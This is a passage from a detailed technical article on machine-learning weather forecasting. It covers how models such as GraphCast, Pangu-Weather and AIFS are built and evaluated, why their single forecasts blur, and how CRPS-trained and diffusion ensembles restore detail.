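Researchers often describe learned weather models as compressing the atmosphere into a smaller internal description, which is only partly true of GraphCast. Its mesh has about 25 times fewer points than the grid, but each mesh node holds 512 numbers where a grid point has 227, so the nodes hold only about 11 times fewer numbers than one weather map. GraphCast also stores information outside the nodes.

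| Part of GraphCast | Places | Numbers per place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weather map | 1,038,240 | 227 | 236 million |
| Full input (two maps and known values) | 1,038,240 | 474 | 492 million |
| Mesh nodes | 40,962 | 512 | 21 million |
| Mesh edges | 327,660 | 512 | 168 million |
| Lists kept at the grid points | 1,038,240 | 512 | 532 million |

The lists at the grid points, which bypass the mesh, hold more numbers than the full input, so the mesh only has to carry information between distant places. The encoder and decoder on their own already produce a rough forecast, whereas a compression program would return the map it started from. Beylich and colleagues found the same in Aurora and in ArchesWeather, a smaller learned model.

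Pangu-Weather is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. It cuts the map into patches and turns each patch into one list of numbers. Each patch then collects information from others, using weights that the network computes from the contents of both. Comparing every grid point with every other would take about a trillion weights. Patches of, for example, four by four points would reduce this to about four billion, because there would be only about 65,000 patches. Pangu-Weather reduces the number further by letting only nearby patches interact, which Lam and colleagues note makes it resemble a graph network. Patches compress the data only if each list is shorter than the data it replaces. Pangu-Weather's maps have 69 numbers per point, so the list for a four-by-four patch would have to be shorter than 1,104 numbers.

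FourCastNet, a 2022 model from a team led by the chipmaker Nvidia, uses a spectral method. A Fourier transform rewrites a map as a sum of waves of different lengths, the network adjusts the waves with trained parameters, and a reverse transform turns the result back into a map. A single multiplication can move an entire weather pattern that repeats every 36° of longitude 3.6° east, a tenth of its length. Because each wave spans the globe, distant places can affect each other in one step. A circle of 1,440 points gives 1,440 wave numbers, so the data shrink only if the network discards some of them.

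Meteorologists have long used principal component analysis to condense weather data. It finds the pattern of departures from the average map that accounts for the most variance in the archive, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. For example, two neighbouring towns might have temperatures that differ from normal by +4 and +5 °C on one day, −3 and −2 on another, and −1 and −3 on a third. The main pattern is roughly "both towns are warm together", and a single number per day for its strength captures 96% of the variance.

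Principal components are fixed patterns that usually stretch across the whole map, and they can only be added together. An archive of 56,980 maps yields at most 56,979 of them. The method chooses patterns that best rebuild the maps, without considering how the weather develops next. A faint dip in pressure that will become a storm adds little variance, so a short list of components would probably lose it. GraphCast's encoder applies the same non-linear rule everywhere, and training adjusts that rule to reduce forecast errors. If the dip matters for tomorrow's map, training pushes the encoder to preserve it.

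### Stored patterns or learned dynamics?

A network could score well either by storing typical sequences of weather maps and blending them, or by encoding something closer to the laws of motion in its parameters. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) examined which of these Pangu-Weather does by giving it situations unlike anything in its training data.

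They started from a seasonal average map x̄, which is smoother than any real day's weather. Pangu-Weather, written N, would normally change this map, so they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

With no disturbance, the average map now stays still, so any movement must come from a disturbance in the starting state or from a steady push f. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to change the weather everywhere at once, since nothing in training prevented it. In all four experiments, it instead spread outwards at a realistic pace.

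They warmed a stretch of the tropics, centred on the longitude of the Philippines, by 0.1 °C a day. Winds near the equator converged towards the heating, as theory predicts. Waves then spread into both hemispheres and by day 20 had changed the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface by more than 100 metres in places.

In a winter experiment, a dip in the 500-hectopascal surface at the western end of the North Pacific jet stream produced a surface storm with fronts, then smaller storms behind it. The same experiment in summer produced much weaker storms.

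The third test began with a 100-metre dip in the 500-hectopascal surface, without any matching wind or temperature disturbance. The air then adjusted as it should on a rotating planet. After one hour it was blowing into the dip at about 5 m/s. After three hours it had reached about 10 m/s and begun to turn clockwise, and by six hours it was blowing almost along the lines of equal height. At the equator, where the effect of rotation vanishes, the wind turned much more slowly.

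**Hurricanes.** Hakim and Masanam placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those that began with a pressure dip of about 5 hectopascals or more intensified rapidly, while the others faded or stayed weak. The strongest one decayed when they removed all water vapour from the starting state.

The hurricane test is the easiest to explain by stored patterns, since ERA5 contains plenty of tropical lows that grew into hurricanes. The unbalanced dip is much harder to explain that way, because real air at this scale almost never gets so far out of balance, so the archive can hardly contain examples. The evidence is only qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the tests themselves and didn't run them on a physics-based model, so they can't say how far Pangu-Weather's answers differ from a good simulation.

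However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on ERA5 to predict past weather from the present, and the predictions stayed useful for 6.5 days back, against 9.1 days forward. Under the laws of physics, this should be practically impossible. Suppose mixing shrinks the temperature difference between two air masses by 40% per step. Running it backwards means dividing by 0.6 each time, so an error of 0.1 °C grows to about 16 °C after ten steps. A physics-based simulation run backwards becomes unstable in this way, whereas a video can be played backwards as easily as forwards.

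In Lorenz 96, networks trained on all the variables at every time step could no longer run backwards, which is how a physical system should behave. The researchers think learned models learn real dynamics rather than treating weather like a video, but the dynamics are those of a smoothed atmosphere that lacks much of the irreversible small-scale mixing.

The archive's limits are clearer for slow processes. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) concludes that learned models capture some dynamics but have major shortcomings beyond medium-range forecasting. One difficulty is the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of reversing winds high above the equator that takes a little over two years. Forty years contain tens of thousands of six-hour steps but only about 17 of these cycles.

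### Looking inside the networks

It is easier to find physical information in a trained network than to show that the network computes with it. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained simple linear classifiers on the output of Aurora's encoder. The classifiers could identify land and sea, extreme temperatures and unstable air, though they did less well on the rarest events. But Aurora receives temperature and a land-sea map as inputs, so these results mainly show that the encoder preserves its inputs.

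In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) applied principal component analysis to the internal values of a small version of Aurora, using 2005 data for the United States. The largest component, which explained 24.1% of the variance, separated winter from summer. Stormy and calm days overlapped, but there were only 17 stormy days, so the test was weak. They also traced which input points mattered most to the model's internal representation of Europe during the Great Storm of 1987. Blanking out the top 1% of these points changed the pressure forecast 3.3 times as much as blanking out random points. Random points would mostly miss the storm, so this is an easy test to pass.

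For GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette found their features by expanding the 512 numbers at each node into 4,096, of which at most 32 could be active at once. The aim was to give each recurring pattern its own number. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with labelled maps of tropical cyclones, their best feature scored 0.48, while the best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01. When they amplified this feature, the predicted winds and pressures of Hurricane Ida stayed in physical balance, except at the strongest setting, which produced a runaway storm.

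The same analysis, run on a copy of GraphCast with random, untrained parameters, produced features that mostly marked particular regions of the globe. These features also followed the day and the seasons, because the input data do. A seasonal rhythm is therefore weak evidence that training taught the model anything.

Some of what GraphCast relies on has no obvious physical meaning. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) studied a feature that stays at the same mesh nodes even when the input weather is rotated around the globe. Removing it raised the error in two-day forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature of similar coverage that follows the land had almost no effect. Many other features tied to the mesh mattered less.

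Features associated with physical phenomena also affect the forecasts. Gu and Last examined seven tropical cyclones that intensified rapidly. Resetting a feature associated with thunderstorms to its normal level reduced the predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, and resetting one associated with low-level rotation reduced it by 3.0. Resetting unrelated features that are active about as often reduced it by less than 0.1.

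Amplifying the thunderstorm feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last tuned the amount of amplification to each storm in hindsight. When they chose it using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4. The rotation feature still reduced the error under the same test, to 2.5 hectopascals. A statistical correction that ignores the model's internals and adds the average error of the other storms did slightly better, with an error of 2.3 hectopascals.

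## How much more accurate are learned forecasts, and measured against what?

ECMWF runs its learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one from the same starting conditions, so its scores give the most direct comparison. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based model. For rain the gain is about 10%, which they equate to between half a day and a full day of extra lead time. The larger, better-known figures for learned models give the share of targets on which they were more accurate, regardless of the margin. GraphCast beat ECMWF's single forecast, HRES, on 90% of targets, and Google DeepMind's later ensemble model, GenCast, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97%.

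### Counting targets

GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 targets, and a statistically significantly lower one on 89.9% of them. A target is one variable at one level and one lead time, such as the temperature at 850 hectopascals three days ahead. Lam and colleagues scored 69 of GraphCast's 227 outputs per grid point: five variables at 13 pressure levels, and four near the surface. They scored each every 12 hours for ten days, which gives 69 × 20 = 1,380 targets. They left out precipitation because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases. The RMSE for each target was calculated over about 730 forecasts from 2018.

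The share of targets a model wins doesn't show how much more accurate it is. A model with a 1% smaller error than its rival on nine targets and a 20% larger error on the tenth wins 90% of the targets, yet its error is 1.1% larger on average. GraphCast won by a wider margin on the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, where its RMSE was 7–14% lower than that of HRES.

The percentage also depends on which targets the researchers include. One hundred of the 1,380 targets are at the 50-hectopascal level in the stratosphere, where GraphCast beat HRES on almost none. Without that level, GraphCast's share of significant wins rises from 89.9% to 96.9%. Many targets are also near duplicates, because a model that predicts the temperature well at 850 hectopascals on day five will probably also predict it well at 925 hectopascals and on day five and a half.

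GenCast produces an ensemble, so its test needed a score for a whole set of forecasts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, used the CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Y is the actual outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between the ensemble members and the outcome. The second lowers the score as the members spread out, so a miss is penalized less when the forecast was more uncertain. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 14, 16 and 18 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 17 °C. The average miss is 1.67 °C and half the average gap between two draws is 0.89 °C, so the CRPS is 0.78 °C. A single forecast of 16 °C has no spread, so its CRPS is its error, 1 °C.

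Price and colleagues compared 50 GenCast members with the 50 perturbed members of ENS for 2019 on 1,320 targets, which cover 44 quantities every 12 hours for 15 days. GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS on 97.2% of the targets. Its largest gains, between 10% and 30%, came mostly in the first three to five days, for surface variables and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere. Price and colleagues also used RMSE to score the average of each ensemble from the same forecasts, and GenCast was significantly better on only 78% of targets.

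### From test years to daily operation

Google DeepMind ran both of those tests on past years, with ERA5 as the starting data, whereas AIFS has had to work in real time. When ECMWF (2025) put the single-forecast version into operation on 25 February 2025, it reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) had already compared it with the 50 members of the physics-based ensemble, checking both against analyses, weather balloons and surface stations.

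A 10% gain is large in this field. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that the five-day error of ECMWF's physics-based model for temperature at 850 hectopascals has fallen by 40% since 1985, and that AIFS lowers it by another 10%. For temperature two metres above the ground, the physics-based model has improved by about 1% a year, while AIFS adds 10–15%, equal to a decade or more of progress at that rate. AIFS's successive forecasts of the 850-hectopascal temperature for the same day also flip back and forth about 20% less than the physics-based model's.

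The physics-based model has kept improving. Its November 2024 upgrade improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, and Haiden and Chevallier call this the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores since 2011.

The latest large comparison is Google's *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), which tested the company's new ensemble model against the second version of AIFS ENS on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's errors for the upper air were about 10% lower in the first week. Six weeks is a short sample, and the developers ran the comparison themselves. Google also cites live evaluations in which the weather company Brightband ranks WeatherNext 3 as the most accurate global model so far.

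### A common test, and the choices inside it

Forecast models are hard to compare when each team picks its own test year, variables and grid. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) supplies shared data and scoring code. It scores every model on forecasts from 2020, averaged onto a 1.5-degree grid (roughly 170 km) so that coarse models aren't penalized for their resolution. It leaves out places where a pressure level lies below the ground. The headline variables include the 500-hectopascal height, the 850-hectopascal temperature, surface temperature and wind, and rain. Rasp and colleagues don't intend it as a single leaderboard, since no one score can identify the best forecast for every use.

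A shared benchmark still needs a definition of the truth. WeatherBench 2 scores learned models against ERA5, and ECMWF's physics-based forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, which forecasters use in real time. The physics-based forecasts start from that analysis. If it put a town at 12.0 °C and ERA5 put it at 12.6 °C, scoring the forecast against ERA5 would give it a 0.6 °C error at the start. The GraphCast and GenCast evaluations also scored each type of forecast against its own reference data.

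Scoring each model against its own analysis removes that handicap, but it can hide errors that the model and the analysis share. If ERA5 is always too cold in some valley, a network trained on ERA5 will learn the same cold bias, and scoring it against ERA5 won't reveal the error.

The starting data can also give learned models an advantage they wouldn't have in real use. ERA5 uses 12-hour assimilation windows, so its estimate for midnight (UTC) draws on observations up to 9 a.m. The operational analysis for midnight only uses observations up to 3 a.m., because forecasters cannot wait for later ones. A forecast that starts from ERA5 at midnight therefore uses six more hours of observations. Lam and colleagues avoided this by starting GraphCast at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when ERA5 also looks only three hours ahead. The start time changed GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5%, which is a large part of a 7–14%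 gain. WeatherBench 2 starts forecasts at midnight and noon, mainly because some of its physics-based baselines were only available for those times, so it doesn't remove this advantage.

In WeatherBench 2, these windows make learned models look alternately better and worse every six hours. For a forecast that starts at midnight, a 6 a.m. target falls within the same ERA5 window, so the network only has to imitate the physics-based model that links the two times. A noon target falls in the next window, so the network also has to predict how the new observations will shift the analysis.

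Learned models keep most of their lead when the starting conditions are fairer. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues also ran GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from operational analyses and got scores very similar to those from ERA5. GraphCast had received extra training on operational data, but Pangu-Weather had not. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model from the same analysis, in a test described by Brocker et al. (2026). AIFS and the physics-based model also start from the same conditions every day, so ECMWF's operational scores are the cleaner evidence.

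The choice of baseline matters as much as the starting data. In WeatherBench 2, the learned single-forecast models have a clearly lower RMSE than HRES, but they beat the average of ECMWF's ensemble only up to three to six days ahead. Averaging lowers RMSE by smoothing away details that the ensemble members disagree on, and the learned models benefit from their own smoothness in the same way. For rain, HRES ranks best on a score that sorts days into dry, light and heavy, but the order reverses on RMSE.

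Yearly averages can also hide how the comparison varies from day to day. Over Europe in 2020, learned and physics-based six-day forecasts both failed around 19 March. On 11 August the learned models did well and the physics-based ones did badly, while on some other days the learned models failed instead.

### Checking against instruments

Weather station measurements are a reference independent of both learned and physics-based models. But stations are concentrated in rich countries, their quality varies, and a thermometer in a valley may not represent the 800 square kilometres of a typical learned model's grid cell. Haiden's comparison suggests that this mismatch accounts for most of the measured temperature error at short lead times, and that forecast error accounts for most of it at longer ones.

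The measured gain in rain forecasts depends on which observations they are scored against. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues found that at early lead times, WeatherNext 3's forecast error, measured by CRPS, was lower than that of the older global ensembles by up to 60% when scored against a satellite-based estimate, up to 30% against American radar, and up to 10% against rain gauges. The model's training data included the satellite estimate, so the largest gain comes from the least independent test.

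The ranking reverses most clearly for 10-metre wind when forecasts are scored against station observations. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, collected ECMWF's learned and physics-based operational ensemble forecasts for 9,246 stations worldwide from July to November 2025. They used the first 60 days to fit statistical corrections, so the scores cover 13 September to 30 November. Without corrections, the physics-based ensemble was better at every lead time from one to 15 days. The learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, had a CRPS about 4% higher (lower is better).

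Both raw ensembles scored worse than a forecast consisting only of the last 50 wind speeds measured at the station. A model predicts wind typical of a whole grid cell, but a station may be sheltered by trees or exposed on a headland.

Post-processing can remove much of that mismatch. Kocsis and Baran's main method replaces the ensemble with a bell curve, cut off at zero because wind speed can't be negative. Its centre μ and width σ come from the ensemble's mean f̄ and variance S²:

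- μ = a + b² f̄
- σ² = c² + d² S²

They fitted a, b, c and d separately for each station and lead time, using the previous 60 days. At a sheltered station the fit might give a = 0 and b² = 0.6, so an ensemble mean of 6 m/s would become a forecast of 3.6 m/s. After this correction, both systems beat the list of past winds up to day 11, and most of the difference between the two systems disappeared.

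| Forecast | Lead time | CRPS of AIFS ENS relative to the physics-based ensemble | Stations with a significant difference | Share of those where the physics-based ensemble was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 day | 4.6% worse | 64.1% | 54.5% |
| Raw | 10 days | 3.7% worse | 52.6% | 55.5% |
| Corrected | 1 day | 2.7% worse | 25.0% | 71% |
| Corrected | 10 days | 0.1% better | 16.0% | 50.4% |

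After correction, the physics-based ensemble was still significantly better for the first four days and at day 15. In the tropics, corrected AIFS forecasts were better at more stations than corrected physics-based ones, at every lead time.

These results conflict with earlier ones. *AIFS-CRPS* reported that from February to September 2024 the learned ensemble had lower wind errors than the physics-based one in the tropics and the northern extratropics, and higher errors only in the southern extratropics. Kocsis and Baran found that the raw physics-based ensemble did better at more stations in all three regions. They point to differences in the months and stations tested, and over 80% of their stations are in the northern extratropics. Two other differences probably matter. The November 2024 upgrade came between the two tests and cut the number of large wind errors in the physics-based ensemble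 by about 10% in the northern extratropics, so AIFS was compared with a better ensemble in 2025. Kocsis and Baran also took each forecast from the nearest grid point, which Rasp, Babenko and colleagues found gives worse scores than interpolating between points, especially for coarser models. This probably affected AIFS more, because its grid spacing is about 30 km, against 9 km for the physics-based ensemble.

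Learned models also did less well on the California wind forecasts that Messori and colleagues review than their global scores would suggest. Measured against station data, they were only comparable to the ECMWF and American global models, and clearly less accurate than a high-resolution regional model.

The headline comparisons also used raw physics-based forecasts, whereas Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues consider post-processed ones a fairer baseline. They note that post-processing can improve the CRPS of physics-based forecasts by up to 20%, and that learned models already do some of it implicitly because their training corrects systematic errors. The same issue affects newer results, such as those for WeatherNext 3, which has a component trained directly on station measurements. Its temperature forecasts for stations kept out of training had a CRPS up to 40% lower than ENS at short lead times.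 ENS received only a correction for the difference in height between its grid and the station, so the gap reflects both better forecasting and better local correction.

### Where the gains are clearest

The evidence is strongest for temperature. AIFS ENS reduces temperature errors by up to 15% at two metres, measured at stations, and by up to 10% at 850 hectopascals. The improvement near the ground is greatest in calm winter weather, when a thin layer of cold air settles under warmer air and physics-based models often get the temperature badly wrong. In the extratropics in winter, AIFS ENS typically makes 10–20% fewer large temperature errors, and occasionally 50% fewer. Haiden found that smaller biases explain only part of this reduction. Forecasts for northern Scandinavia improved but remain poor.

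AIFS's temperature forecasts are worse than physics-based forecasts over complex mountain terrain, where a 28 km grid smooths out the valleys. For surface wind, ECMWF's own advisory committee, reviewing the 2025 results, noted that AIFS did better, especially over Europe and flatter ground. The station study above found the opposite for raw forecasts worldwide, so the wind results remain unsettled. Learned models forecast the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but tend to underestimate their strength. Those that produce a single forecast do worse than HRES on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

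ECMWF's physics-based model isn't always the most accurate physics-based model either. In its September 2025 evaluation report, ECMWF acknowledges that some other centres have overtaken it for surface variables, especially at short range. Germany's weather service leads on two-metre temperature up to day four, which Haiden attributes mostly to a method that keeps retuning uncertain settings in its physics-based model. ECMWF plans to introduce its own tuning in 2027, which substantially reduced errors in tests. Some of the gap between AIFS and physics-based forecasting may therefore close without machine learning.

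### What a forecast costs

Learned models reduce computing much more than they improve accuracy. GraphCast needs under a minute on one chip for a ten-day forecast. GenCast takes about eight minutes on a newer chip for one 15-day ensemble member, and the members can run in parallel. One 15-day run of ECMWF's physics-based model on its 9 km grid takes about 52 minutes on 64 computers with 8,192 processor cores in all, according to Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues. Chantry (2026), in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*, reports that a forecast takes two minutes with AIFS and an hour with the physics-based model. ECMWF estimates that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

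Part of that saving comes from the coarser output. A 28 km grid has roughly a tenth as many columns as a 9 km grid, and a physics-based model could also take time steps about three times as long on it. By that rule of thumb, running the physics-based model at 28 km would cut its computation about 30-fold. AIFS also uses 13 vertical levels, compared with 137 in the physics-based model. The gap in detail is narrowing. WeatherNext 3 predicts surface variables every hour on a grid of about 10 km, though most of its upper-air variables still come every six hours on a 28 km grid.

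The factor of 1,000 also leaves out training. GraphCast's training took 896 chip-days, as much computing as about 1.3 million of its ten-day forecasts. If the energy ratio for AIFS also held for GraphCast, that training would use as much energy as about 1,300 physics-based forecasts. ECMWF's ensemble contains 51 such forecasts, so running it twice a day would use that much energy in less than two weeks. This rough estimate excludes the experiments before the final training run and any later retraining. Pangu-Weather's training took 192 graphics chips 16 days. Even so, a service that makes many forecasts every day would soon save more energy than training used.

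The larger omission is data assimilation, since ECMWF still has to compute an analysis for every AIFS forecast. Producing ERA5 also took decades' worth of physics-based simulation, although ECMWF would have made the dataset for climate research anyway.

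## Why do learned forecasts blur, and how do learned ensembles restore detail?

Single forecasts from learned models get smoother at longer lead times. Storms become shallower, fronts widen and peak winds weaken, even when the weather systems are in roughly the right places. Most of this smoothing comes from the training loss. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and averaging many sharp weather maps gives a smooth one. Learned ensembles such as GenCast, AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 3 are trained on other objectives and generate separate possible outcomes, each with realistic detail.

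### One storm, two towns

Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike town A or town B, bringing winds of 30 m/s to the town it strikes and 10 m/s to the other. A forecast of 20 m/s for both towns is always off by 10 m/s in each, so its mean squared error is 100. A forecast of 30 m/s for one town and 10 m/s for the other is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is off by 20 m/s in both towns, and its mean squared error is 400. Its average is therefore 200, twice that of the blurred forecast.

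The blurred forecast wins even though neither town will ever have a wind of 20 m/s. For any forecast x of an uncertain quantity Y with mean μ, the expected squared error is

E(x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + Var(Y)

The forecast can't change the variance, so the best x is the conditional mean μ, the average of the outcomes that remain possible given the starting state. Here μ is 20 m/s in each town and the variance is 100. Forecasting 30 m/s instead would add (30 − 20)² = 100 to the expected squared error.

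Meteorologists call the underlying problem the double penalty. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong town is penalized once for missing the storm where it struck and again for predicting one where none came. Its error score is 400, while a forecast of 10 m/s everywhere, with no storm, scores 200. The double penalty only complicates the evaluation of physics-based models. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, point out that it does more harm in training, because networks learn to weaken whatever they can't predict.

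They also work out by how much. Suppose real weather patterns of some size have a typical strength of 1, and the forecast patterns have a typical strength of a and a correlation of ρ with the real ones. The expected squared error is then

a² + 1 − 2aρ

which is lowest when a = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast at full strength has an expected squared error of 0.8, and one damped to 60% strength has 0.64.

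The same formula applies separately to each wavelength when a map is rewritten as a sum of waves. Short waves are usually harder to predict than long ones, and all waves get harder to predict with lead time, so the optimal forecast loses small features first and loses more detail as lead time grows. Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment ministry observed this while training a coarse version of GraphCast. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the strength of the predicted waves closely followed their correlation with the real ones. The network first smoothed these waves heavily, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. When training moved on to rollouts of up to three days, smoothing increased at the longer lead times.

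Averaging also distorts quantities that users calculate from the forecast. If a low might pass either north or south of a town, the wind there could be 15 m/s from the west or 15 m/s from the east. These two winds average to zero. In the first version of their paper *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low for this reason, while those from the GenCast model had almost no bias.

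### Lost detail in real forecasts

The best-known evidence for this loss comes from *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023). Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF calculated the energy spectra of Pangu-Weather forecasts from every third day between October 2018 and March 2019. Energy spectra show how much of the variation in a map lies at each wavelength. The spectra of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts barely changed with lead time, but Pangu-Weather's forecasts had less energy than ERA5 at wavelengths below about 500 to 700 km, although the model's grid points are only 28 km apart. Most of the loss occurred in the first 24 hours.

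The difference is hard to see on an ordinary pressure map, but it matters for compact storms. Typhoon Doksuri hit the Philippines, Taiwan and China in July 2023, and its central pressure fell to 944 hectopascals. Five and a half days ahead, the physics-based model predicted 957, and Pangu-Weather predicted a much weaker low of 986.

Bonavita then found that Pangu-Weather does not simply reproduce the average of ECMWF's ensemble, although the argument about conditional means would suggest that it does. In the first 24 hours, the ensemble average kept nearly all of ERA5's energy, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its energy at short wavelengths. After five days, the ensemble average had less energy than Pangu-Weather in medium and large weather systems.

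Both differences probably come from training. The damping that minimises the loss depends on what the network can predict. If it can't place a 400 km feature 12 hours ahead, weakening that feature lowers the loss, even if a physics-based model would have placed it correctly. Subich and colleagues observed that networks learn to smooth fine detail faster than they learn to predict it. Training probably has the opposite effect at five days, because no version of Pangu-Weather trained on steps longer than 24 hours, so training never rewarded the extra smoothing that would lower the loss at that range. Pangu-Weather also trained on absolute error, which favours the median of the possible outcomes over the mean, but the two coincide when the uncertainty is symmetrical.

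Forecasts from GraphCast, which was trained on three-day rollouts, look more like a true average. For Typhoon Hagibis in October 2019, Price and colleagues compared them with the average of 50 GenCast members. The two were similarly blurred one day ahead, and both were blurrier 15 days ahead.

Later work has confirmed the loss of detail but also found the opposite fault. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) compares the energy of forecast winds at the 500-hectopascal level with ERA5. Over five to ten days, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lose energy at small scales. FuXi, another learned model, gains too much there, possibly because noise builds up between grid points. Fine detail in a forecast therefore does not always represent real weather.

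### Sharpening a single forecast

One remedy is to keep the single forecast and change the loss. Subich and colleagues split the squared error at each wavelength into two parts. For real patterns of strength 1, the squared error is

(a − 1)² + 2a(1 − ρ)

The first part penalises patterns of the wrong strength, and the second penalises patterns in the wrong place. The second part contains a, so a network can reduce its penalty for misplaced storms by weakening them. The new loss removes this option:

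(a − 1)² + 2 max(a², 1)(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, full-strength patterns still have a loss of 0.8, but damping them to 60% now raises the loss to 0.96 instead of lowering it to 0.64.

The researchers used this loss to continue training a published version of GraphCast. This took 26 days on one graphics chip, against roughly a year to train a comparable model from scratch. The model's effective resolution, roughly the shortest wavelength at which its patterns keep a realistic strength, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Its forecasts of strong surface winds and tropical cyclone strength also improved. For winter storm Eunice in February 2022, the new version's forecast from three and a half days ahead showed a stronger storm than the original's and was closer to reality.

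ECMWF made a similar choice for the single-forecast version of its own model in May 2026. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that version 2 of AIFS Single smooths less than version 1.1 and has a slightly higher RMSE, but they consider it more useful. At the same time, ECMWF changed the analysis from which forecasts start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. The largest loss, up to 30% for temperatures in parts of the Arctic, comes from the new treatment of snow on sea ice in that analysis.

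However, a single sharp forecast can show only one outcome. In the example of the two towns, it has to place the storm over one of them, and it gives the other no warning. Someone deciding whether to close a school in town B needs to know that the storm has a 50% chance of hitting there.

### Scoring a whole distribution

To train a network to produce such chances, developers need a loss that rewards the correct range of outcomes. Many of them use the CRPS, the average miss minus half the average gap between ensemble members. An equivalent definition shows more directly what it measures:

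CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, y is the value that occurred, and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 where z is at least y and 0 elsewhere. The formula adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and those of a perfect forecast.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike town A, bringing 30 m/s wind there, or town B, leaving A with 10 m/s. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared error in a forecast's cumulative probability across wind speeds, so lower is better. If the storm strikes A, a blurred forecast of 20 m/s has an error of 1 between 20 and 30 m/s, and its CRPS is 1² × 10 = 10. The true distribution, with a 50% chance each of 10 and 30 m/s, has an error of ½ between those speeds, and its CRPS is (½)² × 20 = 5. Both scores are the same if the storm strikes B. A sharp forecast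 that picks one town scores 0 if right and 20 if wrong, which averages to 10, the same as the blurred forecast and worse than the true distribution.

A real ensemble has a limited number of members, so its score must be estimated from them. The fair CRPS does this without favouring large ensembles or small ones. For N members x₁ to x_N,

fCRPS = (1/N) Σₙ |xₙ − y| − 1/(2N(N − 1)) Σₙ Σₘ |xₙ − xₘ|

The ordinary version divides the last sum by 2N² instead. That sum includes the gap between each member and itself, which is always zero, so the ordinary version underestimates the spread of a small ensemble. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) uses the fair version to compare ensembles of 32, 50 and 64 members.

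An ensemble needs at least two members to work, and several developers train with exactly two. The scores below are for town A when each member is an independent draw from the true distribution and the wind turns out to be 30 m/s.

| The two draws | Chance | Average miss | Half the gap between draws | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 and 10 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
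| 10 and 10 | 25% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The average is 5, the same as the exact score. The ordinary version would have given 7.5.

The middle row of the table shows a weakness of the fair CRPS. A pair scores 0 whenever the outcome equals one member or lies between the two, however far apart they are, so forecasts of 30 and 500 m/s would also score 0 if the true wind were 30. Over many training examples, the fair CRPS still penalizes a network that produces values like 500, because the members are independent draws. Sometimes both will be 500, and that pair scores 470. But when one member is exactly right, the score does not push the other toward the outcome, and exact matches are more common because networks usually train with low-precision numbers. *AIFS-CRPS*, the work behind AIFS ENS, therefore introduces an "almost fair" CRPS that combines 95% of the fair version with 5% of the ordinary one.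 With this score, the pair of 30 and 500 gets about 5.9.

### Diffusion: turning noise into weather

GenCast uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. To predict the weather 12 hours ahead, it starts with a map of random noise. A network refines this map many times, using the two most recent weather states to make it slightly more realistic each time. GenCast then adds the result to the current weather map. Thirty of these 12-hour predictions give a 15-day forecast. Each prediction starts from fresh noise, so running the forecast again gives a different but equally plausible outcome.

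A diffusion model is trained to remove a known amount of noise that has been added to real data. The usual training loss is squared error, the same loss that blurs GraphCast's forecasts. Diffusion avoids the blur because the network goes from noise to a finished map in a series of steps rather than all at once.

The storm shows why. Suppose the noisy map has a value of 24 m/s at town A, where the true wind can only be 10 or 30. How much this reveals depends on how noisy the map still is:

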